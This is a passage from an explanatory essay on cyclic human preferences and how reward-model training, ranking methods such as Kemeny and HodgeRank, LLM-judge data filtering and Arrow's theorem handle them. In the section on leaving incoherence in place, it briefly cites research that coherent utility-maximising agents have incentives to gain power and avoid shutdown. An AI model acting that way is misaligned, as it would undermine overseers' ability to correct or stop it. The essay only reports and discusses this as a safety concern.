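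The test would also need to vary the order of the options, because position bias alone could cost an agent money. Suppose an agent is almost indifferent between two hotels and tends to pick whichever is listed first. After each swap, a seller could list the other hotel first and charge a few cents to switch again. The agent would go back and forth, paying every time, even though its preferences contain no cycle. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish this bias from a real cycle, which would remain whichever option came first.

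A low cycle rate gives limited protection against a seller who can choose the options. Claude Opus 4.8 had only 4 clear reversals in 96 comparisons, but a seller needs just one profitable loop and can look for it in advance by questioning another copy of the same model.

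## What does it cost to remove the cycles?

Any method that turns cyclic judgments into a ranking has to contradict some of them. The common methods contradict different judgments, and any response in the eleven-option chain can rank first depending on the method.

### Reversing as little as possible

One way to remove the cycles is to reverse as few majorities as possible. If each majority is an arrow from winner to loser, a *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Reversing the arrows in a smallest such set produces a consistent ranking.

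If people have made only the eleven comparisons in the chain, reversing any one of them breaks the cycle, so there are eleven equally good repairs. The tie disappears if people also compare the other 44 pairs and prefer the later response each time. Then x0 and x10 form a three-way cycle with each of the nine responses between them. Reversing the majority for x0 over x10 breaks all nine cycles, while any repair that keeps that majority needs at least nine reversals. The method therefore overturns the judgment people are surest of and puts x10 first.

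*Kemeny ranking*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, counts individual judgments instead of majorities. It picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest. With 100 judgments on each of the eleven pairs, the totals are:

| Ranking | Contradicted on the steps | Contradicted on the ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x10 first, then x9, down to x0 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| One step reversed, everything else kept | 420 | 10 | 430 |
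| x0 first, then x1, down to x10 | 600 | 10 | 610 |

Kemeny ranking reverses one step, but any of the ten steps is an equally good choice, so any response except x10 can come first. If it reverses the step between x4 and x5, for example, the ranking runs from x4 down to x0, and then from x10 down to x5.

Counting judgments doesn't always preserve the direct comparison, though. If people compare all 55 pairs and prefer the later response 60% of the time in the 44 open ones, ranking x10 above x0 contradicts 80 extra judgments. Keeping x0 above x10 means reversing at least nine other majorities, which contradicts 20 extra judgments for each, or 180 in all, so Kemeny ranking also puts x10 first.

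Both methods are NP-hard. A computer can check the roughly 40 million possible orders of eleven responses one by one, but twenty responses have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders. This growth matters little for a prompt with four or five responses, but much more for a website ranking thousands of products.

### Spreading the error over the whole loop

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) avoid the hard search in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* by fitting a score to each option, a method now known as HodgeRank. It uses least squares to choose the scores whose differences best match the measured preference strengths. What remains after the fit is the cyclic part of the data.

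In the eleven-option chain, the log-odds add up to 6.25 around the loop, while differences between scores must add up to zero. The errors therefore have to total 6.25. Putting the whole error on one comparison gives a squared error of about 39. Sharing it equally among the eleven gives each an error of 0.568 and a total squared error of only 3.55, so least squares shares it. The fitted gap at each step is

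$$0.405-\frac{10(0.405)+2.197}{11}=\frac{0.405-2.197}{11}=-0.163.$$

The gap is negative, so the fit reverses all ten steps and ranks x0 first and x10 last. This ranking, shown in the last row of the table, contradicts 610 of the 1,100 judgments. Least squares produces it because the method makes every error small, even when a small error is enough to reverse a 60% majority.

As with Bradley–Terry training, the result depends on how often people compare each pair. If each step has more than about 5.4 comparisons for every direct comparison of the ends, the fitted scores rise along the chain instead. For Bradley–Terry, the threshold is 4. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the absolute errors rather than their squares. In a single loop with equal weights, this doesn't determine the scores, because every way of dividing the 6.25 among the comparisons gives the same total.

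HodgeRank has an advantage over the other repairs because it reports how much it discards. Jiang and colleagues call this a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the chain, the cyclic part is 55% of the total squared log-odds, compared with 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed. A developer who saw 55% would have good reason to distrust any single ranking.

They also divide the cyclic part into *local* inconsistency, which shows up in loops of three options, and *global* inconsistency, which shows up only in longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is local, they suggest, we should doubt the order of closely ranked items but can trust the order of distant ones. Gourmets might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

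That reading could mislead in a spectrum argument. With only eleven comparisons, the chain has no triangles, so all its inconsistency is global. Once people compare all 55 pairs, any loop can be divided into triangles, so all the inconsistency counts as local. But if people prefer the later response in every open pair, each majority cycle of three includes x0 and x10, the two responses furthest apart in the chain.

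These repairs correspond to different answers to the spectrum argument. Reversing the ends matches the view of Huemer, who distrusts our intuitions about the extremes. Reversing a single step matches the view of people who reject claim 1. The ten tied Kemeny rankings are exactly the ones in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, where each step fails in one ranking out of ten. Least squares amounts to rejecting every step, which most philosophers would not do. A developer who chooses a ranking method therefore takes a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to.

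### Keeping the cycle as a separate part

A statistician can also keep the cycle in the model and describe it as simply as possible. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) start from the same split into a ranking and a cyclic part, then look for the fewest triangles that explain the cyclic part.

In one of their simulations, with 20 items and 30 comparisons per pair, fitting a transitive model to data with a small cyclic part gave about nine times the error of their method. Estimating each pair separately was nearly as bad because it also fit the noise. Their method is designed for data like this, in which most pairs have no cyclic part.

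They also applied it to the 380 matches of the 2022–23 English Premier League season, using the difference in expected goals. A transitive model fitted poorly, and the method selected three of the 1,140 possible triangles of teams. In two of the three, the fitted strengths form a real cycle. In one, Aston Villa are ahead of Brighton, Brighton are ahead of West Ham, and West Ham are ahead of Aston Villa.

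The method needs more data. Singh and Davidov find that a few comparisons per pair can be enough to detect a cycle, but identifying which items are responsible usually takes many more. Each pair of football teams met only twice, so the three triangles are tentative. The method also suits short cycles better than long ones, since it takes nine triangles to build a loop of eleven items. The theory assumes that people have compared every pair. Anyone who needs a league table still has to break the cycles to get one.

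### Does it help if the model sees less?

A reward model scores a response based on its features, so two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues point out that the model therefore doesn't have to handle a cycle among three responses with the same features, because it can't distinguish them.

They measure the *excess loss*, which is how much worse the model predicts people's choices than a model that knew every percentage exactly. For any pair, let p̄ be the share of people who prefer the first response, and let p̂ be the share the reward model predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all the pairs that look the same to the model. Then

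$$\text{excess loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big],$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The first term is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The second is the further loss from fitting one score per response to what remains. The split is exact because log(p̄/p̂) = log(p̄/p̃) + log(p̃/p̂). The ratio p̃/p̂ is constant within a group of pairs that look alike, so replacing p̄ with its group average in the second term leaves that term unchanged.

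Dong and colleagues then use the cycles to prove a lower bound on the second term, the penalty for using one score. For three responses drawn at random, they multiply the square of the cycle sum by p̃(1 − p̃) for the most one-sided of the three pairs. If the model's predictions are no more extreme than the data, the penalty is at least an eighteenth of the average of this product. The bound is fairly loose. For Condorcet's three options, it is about a third of the true penalty.

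As the features become richer, the information lost can only shrink, but the model sees more of the cycles. The eleven-option chain shows both effects, if people compare its eleven pairs equally often and we fit the best scores:

| What the model can distinguish | Information lost | Cost of one score | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all eleven look alike | 0.052 | 0 | 0.052 |
| Every response | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

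The richer model has the lower total. A richer model can always produce the same scores as a coarser one by ignoring the extra features, so if training finds the best scores, adding features can't raise the total.

That makes the experiments harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues used people's ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi, and judgments of dialogues from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. They turned each item into features with a pretrained language encoder and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, as the theory predicts, adding dimensions reduced the information lost and raised the cost of one score. But the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which cycles alone can't explain. Imperfect fitting is a likelier cause. In the tests of direct preference optimization, for instance, they kept the language model fixed and averaged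 its implied scores within each group, so those scores may not have been the best available.

They also show that training doesn't find a good balance by itself. In their model of repeated training, each round fits a reward and then makes high-scoring responses more common. They prove this process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score, so the reward no longer ranks them. The excess loss rose over ten rounds on artificial data.

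So coarse features mostly hide a cycle. If a model's features don't distinguish x0 from x10, the conflict disappears, but so does the information that 90% of people prefer x0 to x10.

### Deleting the judgments that cycle

Developers can instead clean the data before training. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that act as judges. They took answers from 14 models to the questions in AlpacaEval, a standard test, and had Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie.

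For each question, their filter works as follows:

- It finds every group of answers in which a path of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other.
- It ranks the answers within each group by their number of wins.
- It deletes every judgment that disagrees with the resulting order.

Filtering removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained one copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the full data and another on the filtered data, and tested both on answers from seven other models.

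| | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers caught in a non-transitive group | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human judgments | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Deleting a random 20% of the judgments gave results similar to using the full data, so the improvement in consistency came from which judgments were removed, not from having fewer of them. When the judge could declare ties itself, the gains were smaller, and on one of the five test sets the filtered model was less transitive than the unfiltered one.

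The first-row figures are much higher than the cycle rates reported for other judges because they measure something different. A single cycle can put several answers in one group. Ties count as links in both directions, so a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C also counts as non-transitive, like the coffee drinker. Many of those ties come from position bias.

The filter made the judge much more consistent but only slightly more accurate, as we would expect if many of the deleted judgments were close calls. But the filter may also delete correct judgments. Suppose we applied it to the eleven-option chain, with all 55 majorities recorded as wins and the later response winning every open pair. Then x10 has nine wins and x0 has one, so the filter deletes x0's direct win over x10, along with two steps where the responses have equal numbers of wins. All 52 remaining judgments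 favour the later response, so a model trained on them has no evidence that anyone prefers x0 to x10.

### Options that should not matter

With most repairs, the order of two responses can also depend on which others are in the data. If x0 and x10 are the only candidates, any sensible method puts x0 first, because 90% of people prefer it. That order can change when the data also includes the responses between them. If people prefer the later response 60% of the time in every pair except x0 and x10, Kemeny ranking puts x10 above x0 once there are at least five responses in between, even though 90% of people still prefer x0 to x10.

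Judges with consistent rankings couldn't produce exactly these figures, because they break the triangle inequality. But consistent judges don't make the problem go away, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in his impossibility theorem. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state its conditions for a rule that combines people's rankings:

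- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's preference between A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's preferences are transitive.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Pairwise majority voting violates transitivity. Kemeny ranking, Borda count and least squares violate the third condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A developer can also drop the first condition by assuming that judges disagree along one shared dimension. Judging by the election surveys, this assumption is often roughly true.

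Livson and Prokopenko prove that keeping the other four conditions means that, for some set of individual rankings, the group's preferences form a cycle through every option. This is worse than an isolated three-way cycle because it leaves the group with no first or last choice.

### More comparisons, random choices and abstention

Collecting more judgments on distant responses is often the cheapest protection. Because 90% of people prefer x0 to x10, ten judgments on that pair will almost always reveal the conflict. The chance that x10 wins five or more of them is about 0.2%. However, these judgments don't show which comparison is mistaken, and comparing every pair soon becomes expensive as the number of responses grows.

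Another way is to choose at random. Training to a Nash equilibrium does this by giving each response a probability. An agent could also draw one of the ten tied Kemeny rankings at random. Each of these rankings keeps nine of the ten steps and puts x0 above x10, so drawing at random treats the steps more evenly than always violating the same one.

The agent has to draw one ranking and keep it. If it drew a new ranking for every offer, it would accept each upgrade 90% of the time and always swap x10 for x0, so a seller could lead it around the cycle more easily than before. But if each copy draws its own ranking, two users who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason either could discover.

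An agent can also decline to rank some pairs. Suppose it treats any majority below 75% as no preference. All ten steps drop out, and only the preference for x0 over x10 remains. This agent can't be traded around the cycle if it trades only for something it prefers. But it also turns down every upgrade, including any that are real improvements. With a lower threshold it would accept more of them, but at 60% or below the whole cycle returns.

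Handfield's account of incommensurable pains would suggest abstaining at only two of the ten steps, which gives up less. But someone then has to decide which two, and the percentages don't help because they are the same at every step.

### The case for leaving some incoherence in place

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers shouldn't try to make an AI system's preferences fully coherent. One of their reasons is that fully coherent preferences wouldn't be faithful to people's own. People often have no preference between two careers or two ways of organising society, because the values involved are hard to compare. A system that must rank everything will favour one anyway, and may steer people towards it before they have made up their minds.

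They also argue from safety, since researchers have shown that, for a wide range of goals, an agent that maximises a single utility function has an incentive to gain power and avoid being switched off. Coherence may also be impractical, because for many utility functions no agent could compute perfectly consistent choices in a reasonable time. They would rather build tools that are coherent within one task and have no preferences beyond it.

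The obvious reply is that most of this defends gaps in an agent's preferences, not cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Gustafsson's money pumps as a reason for preferences to be acyclic, but they reject his argument that preferences must also be complete. They argue that an agent with gaps can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. They accept gaps that someone could fill to arrive at a coherent set of preferences. A cycle fails that standard, because no additional preference can make it consistent.

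The argument from safety is also weaker than it seems. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so an agent isn't dangerous just because it is coherent, or safe just because its preferences contain a cycle.

Coherence within each task does not guarantee coherence across tasks. A purchasing program that handles one trade per session and keeps no record of earlier trades is consistent within each session, because it only ever compares two options, but it can still pay for all eleven trades in the chain.

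Faithfulness is the best of these reasons, and a faithful model may have to include cycles. If people really prefer each response to the one before it, and also prefer x0 to x10, a model of their judgments that leaves out either fact is inaccurate. But a system can record a cycle without acting on it. A developer could keep a pairwise model as the record of what people said, and give the agent that spends money a fixed ranking or a memory of what it has already held. The ranking would still contradict some of the judgments, but the developer could check the record to see which ones, and change the ranking later without asking everyone again.
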